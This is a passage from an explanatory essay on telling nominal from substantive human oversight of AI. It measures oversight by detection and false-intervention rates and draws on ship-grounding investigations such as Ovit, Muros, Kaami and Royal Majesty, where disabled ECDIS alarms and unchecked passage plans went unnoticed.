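# Telling nominal from substantive human oversight of AI: evidence from ship groundings

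## What it means to supervise an automated system, and how a ship's bridge works

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, the overseer, watches what the system does and steps in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, welfare offices and ships all rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act legally requires it for high-risk AI. Good and bad overseers can be hard to tell apart. Suppose two clerks in a benefits office each approve the same hundred computer-drafted letters, all of which happen to be correct. One clerk checked the income in each letter against the applicant's file, while the other approved the letters without checking anything. The office's log shows the same hundred approvals for both clerks, but only the first would have stopped a letter with the wrong income.

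Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make a similar point about a person who watches a running system and rightly leaves it alone. This person does not change the output, but a defective output "would have been" prevented. Whether oversight is real therefore depends on what the overseer would have done in a case that may never have come up, which an ordinary log does not record.

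### The detection rate and the false-intervention rate

Two probabilities define the difference between the clerks precisely. The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that the overseer intervenes in time when the system is wrong. The false-intervention rate, *f*, is the probability that the overseer intervenes when the system is right. Oversight is substantive when *d* is high and well above *f*. It is nominal when *d* is near zero or about equal to *f*. Oversight is therefore nominal if the overseer never intervenes, and also if the overseer always intervenes, because *d* and *f* are then both 100% and the interventions carry no information about whether the system is wrong.

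Nominal oversight is also called "rubber-stamping" and "hollow oversight", among many other names. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts meaningful oversight with a procedural formality or "symbolic gesture". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently.

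The two rates come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people distinguish a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Research on whether people rely on AI advice to the right degree uses a similar pair. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice (a low *d*), from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice (a high *f*).

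Counting interventions can't replace measuring both *d* and *f*. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. An overseer who stops 80% of the wrong outputs (*d*) and 2% of the right ones (*f*) stops 8 wrong outputs and about 20 right ones. A second overseer who stops 28 outputs at random has the same override rate, 2.8%, but will usually catch no errors. When errors are rare, most of what an overseer stops is correct work, so the override rate mostly reflects *f*.

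Judging oversight by *d* alone misleads in the other direction, because *d* leaves out false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used language models as overseers and had them check work, half of which was flawed. Giving them a detailed record of how each piece of work was produced cut the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised false alarms on correct work from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, that is 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. There is no general figure for how high *d* has to be, because it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

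Measurements of *d* in people doing skilled work are harder to find, but one recent experiment comes close. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 0% over four blocks of ten recordings. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so *d* equals the share of correct final answers, which was 58%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In the first block, the AI made one error in ten and the participants scored 81%, which puts *f* between 10% and 21%.

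These overseers exercised some judgment of their own, but they were not a strong safeguard against the AI's errors. Only six of the 48 mentioned, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable. Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation. Their unaided answers got no worse over the four blocks, yet in the last block their final answers were right only 52% of the time, because many replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. The experiment covered one isolated task in a laboratory, and in the last block the sound and the picture also came from different recordings, so the exact figures should not be generalized far. This pattern is called automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, defines as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs.

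### What the detection rate depends on

An overseer needs at least five things to catch an error, and if any one is missing, *d* can fall close to zero however good the others are.

- Information independent of the system. The clerk with the applicant's file can see that the income is wrong; a clerk who sees only the letter cannot. Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight presupposes an ability to assess the situation at least partly independently of the system, and that long use of a system can wear this ability away, as people come to see risks the way the system presents them.
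- Skill. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate noticing a cue from interpreting it correctly. An overseer can fail at either.
- Time. When a car brakes by itself in an emergency, the event is over before the driver could correct it. Baum and Laux conclude that nobody meaningfully oversees the braking as it happens, though a person can still adjust its settings beforehand.
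- Authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but, as the EDPS briefing notes, the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Formal power may not be enough if using it is bad for one's career, which is why *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* also asks whether the organisation protects its reviewers.
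- Attention. People are poor at long stretches of passive watching, and Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of whatever the AI produces.

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, gives a shorter list: access to the relevant knowledge, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The last item is a useful addition because an overseer can have the information, skill and time to do the job but not care about it.

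### Overseeing and controlling

Controlling a system means deciding what it does, for instance by choosing a ship's route or setting its heading. Overseeing a system means watching it work and correcting it when necessary. Writers on AI disagree about where control ends and oversight begins. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) count real-time human monitoring as control and reserve "oversight" for governance and review after the event, so by their definition an officer who watches an autopilot is exercising control.

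Baum and Laux distinguish two roles by their causal effect on a process. A "gate" is someone whose approval the process needs before it can continue, and a "switch" is someone who can interrupt a process that would otherwise run by itself. They reserve "human oversight" for switches who are prepared and able to act. The term "overseer" is broader here and covers anyone assigned to watch an automated system and correct it, whether gate or switch, because both have a *d* and an *f*.

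On a ship, the master who must check a route before departure acts as a gate, and the officer who watches the autopilot at night acts as a switch. That officer also sets the autopilot's heading, so the same person controls and oversees the system during a four-hour watch. Baum and Laux warn that combining these roles can leave an overseer without the necessary critical distance.

### The people on the bridge and the plan they follow

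The bridge is the room from which the crew navigates the ship. The master, or captain, commands the ship and is responsible for its safety but is not always on the bridge. The officers take turns in charge of navigation there, and the one on duty is the watchkeeper, whom accident reports call the officer of the watch. *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), describes a typical rota on a chemical tanker that ran onto the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait. The second officer had the watch from midnight to four, the chief officer from four to eight and the third officer from eight to noon, and then the cycle repeated.

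STCW, an international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, sets out the duties of the watchkeeper and the lookout. Before taking over, a watchkeeper must confirm the ship's position and intended track and note the dangers to expect during the watch. Once in charge, the watchkeeper must positively identify all relevant navigational marks, such as the lit buoys around a shoal. The lookout, often a junior crew member, watches the sea and must not take on any task that interferes with this.

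All of them work from a passage plan, the berth-to-berth route drawn as straight legs between waypoints. On many ships the second officer prepares it. The convention makes the master responsible for ensuring the route is properly planned before the ship sails, and the safety manual of *Ovit*'s managers required the master to assess the whole passage with the officers. This second check of the plan takes real work. The route loaded on *Ovit* had 47 waypoints over 2,750 nautical miles, and a single leg over shallow water is enough to wreck the ship.

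### The instruments

The simplest autopilots hold the compass heading that the watchkeeper sets, and more elaborate ones steer along the planned route. Neither kind steers by the depth of the water, so an autopilot that is working correctly will still take a ship onto a sandbank if the heading or route leads there.

The electronic chart display and information system, or ECDIS, shows the ship's position on a digital chart and has replaced paper charts on many ships. Three of its functions matter most for groundings:

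- The safety contour is the depth line that divides safe from unsafe water. The crew enters a depth that allows for the ship's draught, for the way a moving hull sinks lower in shallow water and, where necessary, for the tide. If the chart has no line at that depth, the display moves to the next deeper one, so that a setting of 15 metres becomes 20 on a chart with lines every 10 metres. If the crew enters nothing, the setting is 30 metres. An alarm sounds when the ship is about to cross the line, with a warning time that the crew also chooses.
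- The cross-track limit is the distance from the planned route beyond which the ECDIS raises an alarm. It measures obedience to the plan. If the plan itself leads over a shoal, a ship exactly on its line will never set this alarm off.
- The route check scans a planned route, and a strip of water on either side of it, for charted dangers. AMSA, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, advised in a 2021 bulletin that crews should use it together with a visual check of the whole track at a suitable chart scale.

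The crew's settings therefore decide much of what the ECDIS will warn about. If the crew sets the contour too deep, alarms sound in safe water, and watchkeepers learn to ignore them. Under the 2006 performance standards of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, an ECDIS "should give an alarm" before the ship crosses the contour. In November 2022 the agency adopted new standards, IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022). Under these, "it should be possible to select" such an alarm, as quoted in the International Hydrographic Organization's *S-52 updated for IMO S-100 ECDIS Performance Standard MSC.530(106)*.

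A watchkeeper who only follows the ship's symbol along the planned route on the screen has no independent check on the plan. Independent information comes from the buoys and lights outside the window, the radar, and the echo sounder, which measures the depth under the hull.

Two more devices recur in accident reports. The bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS), or watch alarm, sounds unless the watchkeeper shows signs of activity at set intervals, for example by pressing a button. It can reveal that an officer has fallen asleep, but it stays silent if the officer is awake and looking at the wrong thing. In a safety flyer to the shipping industry, MAIB (2023) complained that crews often circumvented the international requirements for a watch alarm and for a dedicated lookout in darkness. The voyage recorder (VDR), the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, stores bridge audio,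 radar and ECDIS images, and data from the ship's sensors.

### Who inspects a ship

Several bodies inspect a merchant ship. The company that manages the ship audits it against the company's own safety manual. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, enforces the international conventions on board. Classification societies, private bodies such as the American Bureau of Shipping, survey the hull and equipment and issue certificates. Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships that visit its ports and can detain them. Oil companies, which do not want their cargo on a badly run tanker, share their inspectors' findings through the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE).

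These visits are frequent. In the thirteen months before it grounded, the tanker *Ovit* had an audit by its managers, a flag state inspection, a survey by its classification society and, ten days before the accident, a SIRE inspection.

### Why groundings are useful evidence, and where they fall short

When a ship runs aground, the error is clear afterwards, because the water was too shallow and the chart usually showed it. In many other jobs that people now share with AI, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the system was wrong. Two recruiters, for example, can disagree for years about whether an applicant should have been rejected. The people overseeing the ships' automated systems were also qualified officers doing their real work, with their own lives at stake.

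The evidence also tends to survive. After the *Ovit* grounding, MAIB took positions from the voyage recorder and replayed the approach in a bridge simulator with two ECDIS displays, one using the ship's own settings and the other the best settings available. Such a replay can show what a careful watchkeeper would have seen, and when, which nobody can reconstruct from the benefits office's log. The investigators are independent of the shipping company and publish their reports. British regulations make preventing future accidents the sole objective of an investigation and bar the use of MAIB's report in court proceedings to attribute blame, so crews have somewhat less reason to hide what they did.

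The main weakness of this evidence is that investigators look only at failures. When a watchkeeper notices that the route crosses a shoal and turns away, normally no one writes a report. Accident files include the errors that overseers missed but not those they caught, so no one can calculate *d* from them. The same gap affects every marker, meaning any observable sign that might help to tell nominal from substantive oversight. If investigators find silenced alarms on many ships that ran aground, the finding means little until someone knows how many ships with silenced alarms arrive safely.

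For *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021), MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, interviewed 155 ECDIS users and observed crews on 31 ships of various types during ordinary voyages in European waters. *Application and usability of ECDIS* also discusses "inappropriate" safety settings and chart scales, as well as disabled alarms. These habits are evidently not confined to ships that run aground, so a disabled alarm is by itself weak evidence that nobody on the bridge would notice a shoal.

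## Three groundings with an electronic chart in use

Between 2013 and 2020 the cargo ships *Ovit*, *Muros* and *Kaami* ran aground off the British coast in much the same way. On each ship a qualified officer had an electronic chart display (ECDIS) in view while the autopilot held the headings of the planned route, which led over a charted shoal. In each case, somebody had made an error in the plan a few hours or days earlier, and standing conditions, meaning settings and habits that were mostly older than the plan, kept it from being caught. Before the plan existed, an inspector could have found only the standing conditions.

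### *Ovit*, Dover Strait, 18 September 2013

*Ovit*, a 117-metre tanker, was carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi. The second officer normally planned the ship's routes but expected to leave soon, so the master gave the job to the third officer, who was on his first contract since qualifying. The third officer drew the route three days before the accident, while the ship lay at anchor, and checked it by scrolling along the screen and zooming in on each leg. He did not notice that one leg crossed the Varne Bank, and he ticked "no" beside "Are there any routing hazards?" on the company's planning checklist. The second officer gave him no help, and the master did not look at the route before the ship sailed.

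MAIB reconstructed the night's events from the voyage recorder and other records, and used its simulator replay to determine when the ship crossed the safety contour and when the grounding alarm was due. All times are UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0230 | The chief officer took over the watch, with a deck cadet as lookout. He did not look ahead along the route. He matched the ECDIS scale to the radar's and sat down in front of the two screens. |
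| 0251 | The ship crossed the 30-metre safety contour. |
| about 0300 | The chief officer changed the autopilot heading from 206° to 225°. |
| about 0409 | The lit buoys on either side of the bank came into view, five nautical miles off. |
| 0411 | An alarm sounded at Dover Coastguard, and the operator cancelled it. |
| 0417 | The ship passed close to the Varne light float and crossed the 30-metre contour again. |
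| 0427 | The ship passed over a charted depth of 13 metres, which triggered the ECDIS grounding alarm in the replay. |
| 0432 | The ship began to slow down. |
| 0434 | The ship stopped on the bank. |
| 0437 | An engine alarm sounded. The chief officer set the propulsion to zero and telephoned the master, who stayed in his cabin. |
| 0443 | The second engineer reported that propulsion was available. The chief officer applied power, the ship did not move, and he assumed that the engines were still at fault. |
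| 0449 | The coastguard called to say that the ship might be on the Varne Bank. The chief officer reported an engine breakdown and, when the operator asked, put the depth under the keel at about 10 metres. |
| 0453 | The chief officer zoomed in on the ECDIS and realised that the ship was aground. |

The buoys were in view for about 25 minutes before the ship stopped, which MAIB considered ample time to identify them, spot the error in the plan and turn away. The cadet saw flashing white lights through his binoculars but neither identified nor mentioned them. The chief officer was using the ECDIS only to check whether the ship was on its planned line. The ship was near enough to that line, 202 metres to the left of it when it stopped, but the plan itself was wrong.

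The settings on the ECDIS made it very unlikely that anything else would catch his attention.

- **Safety contour.** The company's manual gave a formula, (draught + squat) × 1.5, where squat is how far the moving hull sinks. For *Ovit* this comes to (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres. The chart had no line at that depth, so the ECDIS would have moved to the 20-metre line. The setting was instead 30 metres, the manufacturer's default. Water 25 metres deep is perfectly safe for a ship that draws 7.9 metres, but the display marked it as unsafe. Crossing the line was routine, and the officers had probably long since stopped noticing it.
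- **Danger highlighting.** This was set to "never". On this model the choice almost certainly also disabled the mandatory contour alarm.
- **Cross-track limit.** This was 0.00 nautical miles, so the slightest departure from the line raised an alarm, and the system's log held a great many of them. In the terms used for overseers, this alarm had a false-intervention rate close to 100%, so its going off told the officer nothing.
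- **Sound.** The ECDIS sent no signal to its own loudspeaker. MAIB could not tell whether the installer had left the connection unconfigured or someone had tampered with it later. The officers had worked without an audible alarm for a considerable time and had not reported the fault.
- **Chart scale.** The officer was using a chart at 1:350,000, although the ship had one at 1:45,000. Vertical bars across the screen warned that detail might be missing. He did not know what they meant.

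The watch alarm was off as well, and nobody had set an alarm depth on the echo sounder.

By a rough calculation, these settings lost the crew at least 22 minutes of warning. The ECDIS was set to scan 15 minutes ahead. By 0427 the ship was over a charted depth of 13 metres, so it must already have crossed the 20-metre line. A working alarm on that line would therefore have sounded by 0412 at the latest, and the ship stopped at 0434.

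The route check should have exposed the error before the ship left Rotterdam. When MAIB's inspectors opened the check page for this route, it listed the Varne Bank as a grounding risk and was marked at the top to show that the route was unsafe. But the page also had the words "no alarms" further down, which referred to the system's data inputs. The inspectors showed the page to the ship's officers, all of whom had taken a general ECDIS course and another on this model, and the officers took those words to mean that the route had no hazards. So it is far from certain that running the check would have prevented the grounding.

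The error in the plan was a single leg that an inexperienced officer had drawn three days earlier. The alarm had been silent for much longer, and the bridge team's habits very probably went back much further too. *Ovit* had passed through the Dover Strait three times in the previous three months without harm, and inspectors had reported no serious fault in its navigation.

### The operator who chose "authorise"

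Dover Coastguard also oversaw *Ovit* from ashore. Its radar display projects each ship's movement six minutes ahead. If the projection enters a zone around the Varne Bank, an alarm sounds and the ship's symbol flashes red. The operator is then supposed to find out what the crew intends and, if the ship is in danger, warn them by radio.

A menu offers two responses. "Acknowledge" stops the sound but leaves the symbol flashing, and the alarm sounds again when the ship itself enters the zone. "Authorise", meant for ships that can safely cross the bank, permanently stops both the sound and the flashing. At 0411 the operator, who was talking to another ship by radio, chose "authorise" for *Ovit* and returned to the conversation.

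The operator was a trainee working unsupervised while both fully qualified members of the watch were on a meal break. Staff had received the alarm procedure by email, but it was not in the written instructions or the training. MAIB thought a clear radio warning at 0411 would have had a good chance of preventing the grounding.

A single approval cannot establish anyone's detection rate, but this one plainly did not depend on whether the ship was in danger. The screen did not show this. *Ovit*'s symbol turned black and stopped flashing, as it would have if the operator had called the ship, asked for its draught and correctly let it through. The coastguard has since restricted "authorise" to watch managers and senior watch managers, but this does not change what an approval looks like afterwards.

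### *Muros*, Haisborough Sand, 3 December 2016

*Muros*, a 90-metre bulk carrier, was taking fertiliser from Teesport in north-east England to Rochefort in France. The master signed the passage plan only after the ship had sailed, as he usually did. During his evening watch he noticed that the plan followed a longer route than the one he knew. When the second officer came to relieve him at 2350, he told her to change it, and about twenty minutes later he left the bridge.

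According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017), she dragged four waypoints westwards with the mouse and then scanned the new line from south to north. The line looked too close to shallow water near a shoal called Cross Sand, so she zoomed in. The ECDIS switched to a more detailed chart, which showed that the line was more than a mile clear. A little further north, the line also looked close to Haisborough Sand. She assumed the margin would be about the same, so this time she did not zoom in. The line actually ran straight across the sand, where parts of the seabed lay less than five metres down, and the ship drew just over six metres.

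MAIB repeated her check on the same model of ECDIS and found why the check had misled her. At Cross Sand, the coarse chart (1:700,000) showed the route crossing the 10-metre contour, while the detailed chart (1:90,000) showed the contour more than two miles from the route. She had just seen the coarse chart produce a false alarm, and she treated the next alarm as false too.

She had another chance to catch the error when she saved the route. The ECDIS automatically ran its route check and produced more than 3,000 warnings, including Haisborough Sand. She knew that the check covered the whole voyage, including the harbour approaches at both ends, so she assumed the warnings came from those approaches and closed the window. She also knew how to check one leg at a time, which would have given her a far shorter list, but she preferred to rely on her eyes.

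At 0208 she turned the ship towards a waypoint on the far side of the sand. The ship crossed the 10-metre contour at about 0218. Two minutes later she noticed that the speed had dropped to 9.1 knots, which puzzled her because neither the wind nor the sea had changed. She did not realise that shallow water could be slowing the ship. At 0248 the speed fell to 0.8 knots, and she called the master and said she did not know why. *Muros* stayed on the sand for six days.

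The safety contour on *Muros* was sensible. It was set to 8.5 metres, and the ECDIS used the 10-metre line. But three separate things kept the contour alarm from sounding:

- The function that scans the water ahead of the ship was not active.
- Someone had disabled the sound with software that normally only service engineers use.
- The safety depth, a separate setting that highlights individual soundings on the chart, was 7 metres, which is shallower than the contour. MAIB's tests showed that this model raises no contour alarm in that case.

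Several of these settings were locked with a password that the officers reportedly did not know. MAIB could not find out who had made the changes or when. The crew considered the lack of alarms an advantage. A working alarm, set to the ten-minute warning time shown on the settings page, would have gone off at about 0208, forty minutes before the ship stopped.

The watch alarm was on, unlike *Ovit*'s, and required a response every three minutes. The lookout was better placed to reach the button and kept pressing it. MAIB suspected that the second officer was barely alert at that hour and may have fallen asleep for short periods. The alarm could not have revealed this, because it showed only that somebody on the bridge was awake.

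The *Muros* grounding is harder to attribute to ignorance than the *Ovit* grounding, because MAIB found that the second officer knew the ECDIS and its menus well. She had drawn the route herself and believed it was safe. The company's procedures required the master to approve every plan, but he never saw this one, and for the rest of the watch she was the only navigator who could have discovered that the route was unsafe. MAIB noted two easy remedies that neither of them seems to have considered. The master could have kept the watch until she finished the plan, or she could have called him back to look at it.

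### *Kaami*, the Little Minch, 23 March 2020

*Kaami* had only two navigating officers, the master and the chief officer. While the ship was in port at Drogheda in Ireland, the chief officer was busy with the cargo, so the master planned the voyage to Slite in Sweden. According to MAIB's *the grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021), this took him an hour and a half to two hours. He clicked waypoints onto a chart at an unsuitable scale and relied on his memory of the Little Minch, the passage between the Inner and Outer Hebrides. One leg of the route crossed a shoal called Sgeir Graidach.

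The company's manual assumed that the chief officer would plan each voyage and the master would approve it. It gave no instructions for a voyage that the master had planned. The chief officer knew that good practice called for a second check, but he did not feel it was his place to check the master's work. The master had planned every voyage in the month since the two men joined *Kaami*, so none of those plans had a second check, and nothing had gone wrong.

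The chief officer took over the watch just before 2300 on 22 March, after about three hours' sleep. At 0135 a watchkeeper on the fishing vessel *Ocean Harvest* radioed him to warn that *Kaami* was heading into "shoal waters". He answered promptly, thanked the caller, confirmed that he understood and said that he would change course in the next few minutes. Soon afterwards he turned 10 degrees to starboard, and at 0141 the ship struck Sgeir Graidach. The insurers accepted the ship as a total loss.

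The turn that took the ship onto the rock was the next one in the plan, not a response to the warning. The chief officer trusted the master's route and thought the caller meant the Shiant Islands, about seven nautical miles ahead. To anyone listening on that channel, he would have sounded like an attentive officer about to correct his course. He had the right information about six minutes before the impact, which MAIB judged was enough time to turn away, but he misinterpreted it, and fatigue probably played a part.

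*Kaami*'s safety contour was set to 5.00 metres, but the ship drew 5.40 metres at the stern. Ignoring the tide, the display showed some water as safe where the ship would have been aground. Nobody had changed the setting since the crew came aboard a month earlier. The volume of every alarm was at zero, and the two functions that scan ahead of the ship were off. Even if the main one had been on, it would have scanned only three minutes ahead, or about half a nautical mile at *Kaami*'s speed, which is less notice than the fishing vessel gave.

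After the accident, MAIB ran the route check on the master's plan, and it returned 479 errors. Run on just the leg where the ship grounded, it returned 15, including two isolated dangers and the crossing of the safety contour. A master who read those 15 lines would very likely have found the shoal, but one faced with all 479 might well have closed the window, as the second officer of *Muros* did. MAIB concluded that *Kaami*'s master had not run the check, but the ECDIS held no evidence either way, so an auditor who inspected it before the ship sailed could not have told whether anyone had checked the route. The company's audit, a month before the grounding, covered voyage planning and ECDIS use and found nothing wrong.

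The investigators also found that the same route crossed the safety contour again north of Denmark. If *Kaami* had missed Sgeir Graidach, it could have run aground there a few days later.

### The same conditions on other ships

Investigators had seen most of this before, and they have seen it since.

- *LT Cortesia* (container ship, Varne Bank, January 2008): German investigators found unsuitable contour and alarm settings on the ECDIS, as MAIB recounts.
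- *CFL Performer* (cargo ship, Haisborough Sand, May 2008): the chief officer changed the route so that it crossed the sand, the master did not check it, and nobody had set the zone that the ECDIS scans for dangers.
- *CSL Thames* (bulk carrier, Sound of Mull, August 2011): the third officer turned off a safe route to avoid other vessels and did not see the silent grounding alarm on the screen.
- *Commodore Clipper* (ferry, off Guernsey, July 2014): the contour was unsuitable, the crew ignored the cross-track alarm, and the company had let its ships turn off the sound because crews found it distracting.
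- *Priscilla* (cargo ship, Pentland Skerries, July 2018): the crew was not using the safety corridors and warning zones on the ECDIS, and MAIB adds that the coastguard officers on duty did not notice the ship until a colleague in Orkney alerted them.
- *Roebuck Bay* (Australian cutter, Henry Reef): the crew amended an old route and accidentally drew it over the reef. The ECDIS flagged the danger, but the crew missed it, according to Naval Today's *ATSB*, a news report on the findings of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

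With the three main cases, this makes nine ships, and on at least five of them the ECDIS could make no sound. On *Muros*, *CFL Performer* and *Roebuck Bay*, the leg that led to the grounding came from a change to an existing route. This helps in deciding where to look, because a late change can easily escape the checks that the original plan went through. The list leaves out any ships with the same settings that arrived safely.

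The plan for *CSL Thames*, by contrast, had nothing wrong with it. MAIB's *Grounding of CSL Thames in the Sound of Mull* (2012) also includes a calculation that shows why a safety contour shallower than the draught is dangerous. The ship drew 10.63 metres and sank another 0.9 metres through squat, while the tide added 1.4 metres of water. It would therefore touch bottom at a charted depth of 10.63 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 10.13 metres. The safety contour, which was meant to mark the danger, was set at 10 metres, so the ship would run aground before reaching it.

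The grounding alarm appeared on the screen at about 1018, seven minutes before the impact, but the third officer was looking out of the window and at the radar. Because he knew that the ECDIS was designed to warn him of shallow water, he felt no need to check the ship's position for a quarter of an hour. The buzzer he was relying on was disconnected, and a silenced alarm does more harm when the overseer is relying on it. MAIB added that he might not have heard a working buzzer either, since the master was playing loud music on the bridge.

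### Two groundings from 2025

A recent accident in the Öresund, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, shows that correct settings and a working alarm may not be enough to prevent a grounding. On 31 May 2025 the 180-metre bulk carrier *Meshka* ran onto a shoal off Landskrona in good visibility. Three people were on the bridge, including the master. The safety contour was set to 9.90 metres, for a draught of 7.21 metres, and the ECDIS raised an alarm as the ship approached the 10-metre line. Someone acknowledged the alarm, but nobody acted on it. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK, 2026) blamed the accident on inadequate voyage planning.

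The alarm came only within about three minutes of the grounding, and the crew had already missed several other signs. The ECDIS held only a coarse chart of the strait, at 1:180,000, which left out the buoys the ship was passing. By the time the master noticed a buoy that was missing from the screen, the ship was already entering shallow water. He ordered the helm over and reduced the engine speed, but it was too late. The coastal reporting service called with a warning as the ship touched bottom.

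On *Meshka*, unlike on *Muros* and *Kaami*, someone other than the planner reviewed the route. The second officer ran the route check and read through the table of results. But the route had 92 legs and the table could list no more than 51, a limit that the manufacturer's manual did not mention. To see the rest, he would have had to follow the route across the chart leg by leg, as the manual instructed. The master reviewed the plan next. SHK found that he approved it because he took the fact that the check had been run as confirmation that the water was deep enough. The other officers read the plan and signed it. All of them had relied on one incomplete table, and none of the later reviewers checked the shoal independently.

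In the other recent case, a safety check may have hindered the crew. ATSB (2026) reports that the cruise ship *Coral Adventurer* ran onto a reef in Papua New Guinea before dawn on 27 December 2025, with 80 passengers and 44 crew on board. The chief mate had modified the route into the harbour during the watch and tried to switch to the new version at 0512, close to the first of two tight turns. ATSB's *Grounding of Coral Adventurer, Nussing Island* states that the ECDIS would not load a modified route until someone had run the route check on it, so the mate began to run the check at that point.

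The ship missed its turning point a minute later. The mate got it back to the planned track, but it overshot the second turn too, and the mate lost track of its position in the dark. The master came onto the bridge at 0524 and saw shallow water ahead about 15 seconds before the ship struck, according to The Maritime Executive's *ATSB* (2026). The compulsory check took up the attention of the officer steering the ship at a critical turn, even though such a check is a sensible answer to what happened on *Muros* and *Kaami*. ATSB has so far published only the sequence of events, so it is not yet known how much the delay contributed.

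## Groundings and a near miss under autopilot

On most of the ships described so far, the planned route led over a shoal. *Royal Majesty*, *Manawanui*, *NCL Salten* and *Kairit* were supposed to stay in safe water, but under autopilot they drifted off course or missed a turn. Each had an officer in charge on the bridge. The officers of *Royal Majesty* plotted the ship's position every hour, but always from the same faulty source. The officer on *Manawanui* saw that the ship was not turning but did not realise that the autopilot was still steering. The officers on *NCL Salten* and *Kairit* were asleep. Any of these three failures can reduce the detection rate to zero, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

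### *Royal Majesty*, off Nantucket, 10 June 1995

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The next evening, in clear weather and a calm sea, it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles west of its intended track, and the crew had failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

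An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track and used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The cable from the receiver's antenna ran unprotected across the bridge roof, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable came loose at the antenna. The satellite signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at 1311.

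The receiver then switched to dead reckoning. It started from the last known position and added the distance and direction that the ship had travelled since, according to the speed log and the compass. The result took no account of the push of wind and current. The receiver signalled the change in four ways, none of which alerted the officers:

- It chirped for one second. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, so he probably could not hear it.
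- Its small screen showed the letters "SOL" and "DR", for a missing satellite solution and dead reckoning. The officers knew what these meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them, although they read coordinates off the same screen every hour.
- It marked its data as invalid. STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to read this mark, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send empty data fields.
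- It closed an electronic switch intended for an external alarm. The installer had not connected one.

### Why the position alarm stayed silent

The autopilot had a safeguard against position errors. It calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and compared this with the position from the receiver. If the two were more than 200 metres apart, a loud alarm sounded.

Suppose the compass and speed log indicate a movement *D* over some interval, and wind and current add a drift *w*. A working GPS receiver reports *D* + *w* and the autopilot calculates *D*, so the two positions are *w* apart. A receiver in dead-reckoning mode also reports *D*, because it uses the same compass and speed log. The difference is then *D* − *D* = 0, however large *w* becomes.

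Even with a working receiver, the alarm caught sudden jumps better than slow drift. After each successful comparison, the autopilot restarted its own calculation from the receiver's position, so small differences did not add up.

A second alarm was supposed to sound if the ship strayed more than 200 metres from the programmed track, but it also relied on the receiver's position. The autopilot kept that calculated position on the track while wind and sea pushed the ship itself to the west-southwest. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 and a half hours, an average of half a knot. At that rate a ship moves 200 metres sideways in about 13 minutes, so an alarm that used the ship's true position could have sounded within the first hour.

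### The officers' checks

The officers did more checking than some officers on the ships that grounded while using an electronic chart, but almost everything they checked depended on the GPS receiver.

| Check | Where the information came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly position on the paper chart | GPS receiver | On track |
| Map on the radar screen | GPS receiver | On track |
| Alarm comparing two positions | Compass and speed log, for both positions | Silent |
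| Alarm for leaving the track | GPS receiver | Silent |
| Buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes | Radar echo, which the officer identified with the help of the GPS position | Wrong buoy |
| Master's question about the next buoy | Second officer, who relied on the GPS | "Seen" |

The buoys could have provided an independent check. The master asked the chief officer three times whether the ship had passed the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 1845 the chief officer found a radar echo where and when he expected that buoy. He could not see the buoy because of the glare of the setting sun, but the GPS position showed the ship on track, so he assumed the echo came from the right one. The NTSB thinks it probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The chief officer told the master that the ship had passed the entrance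 buoy and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had never seen it, and the master did not ask whether he had.

The second officer did not see the next buoy, but when the master asked about it at about 2145 and again at about 2200, he said that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy. The master's question was a sensible attempt to get information from outside the automated system, but the second officer based his answer on the GPS.

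The bridge had several independent sources that would have shown the error:

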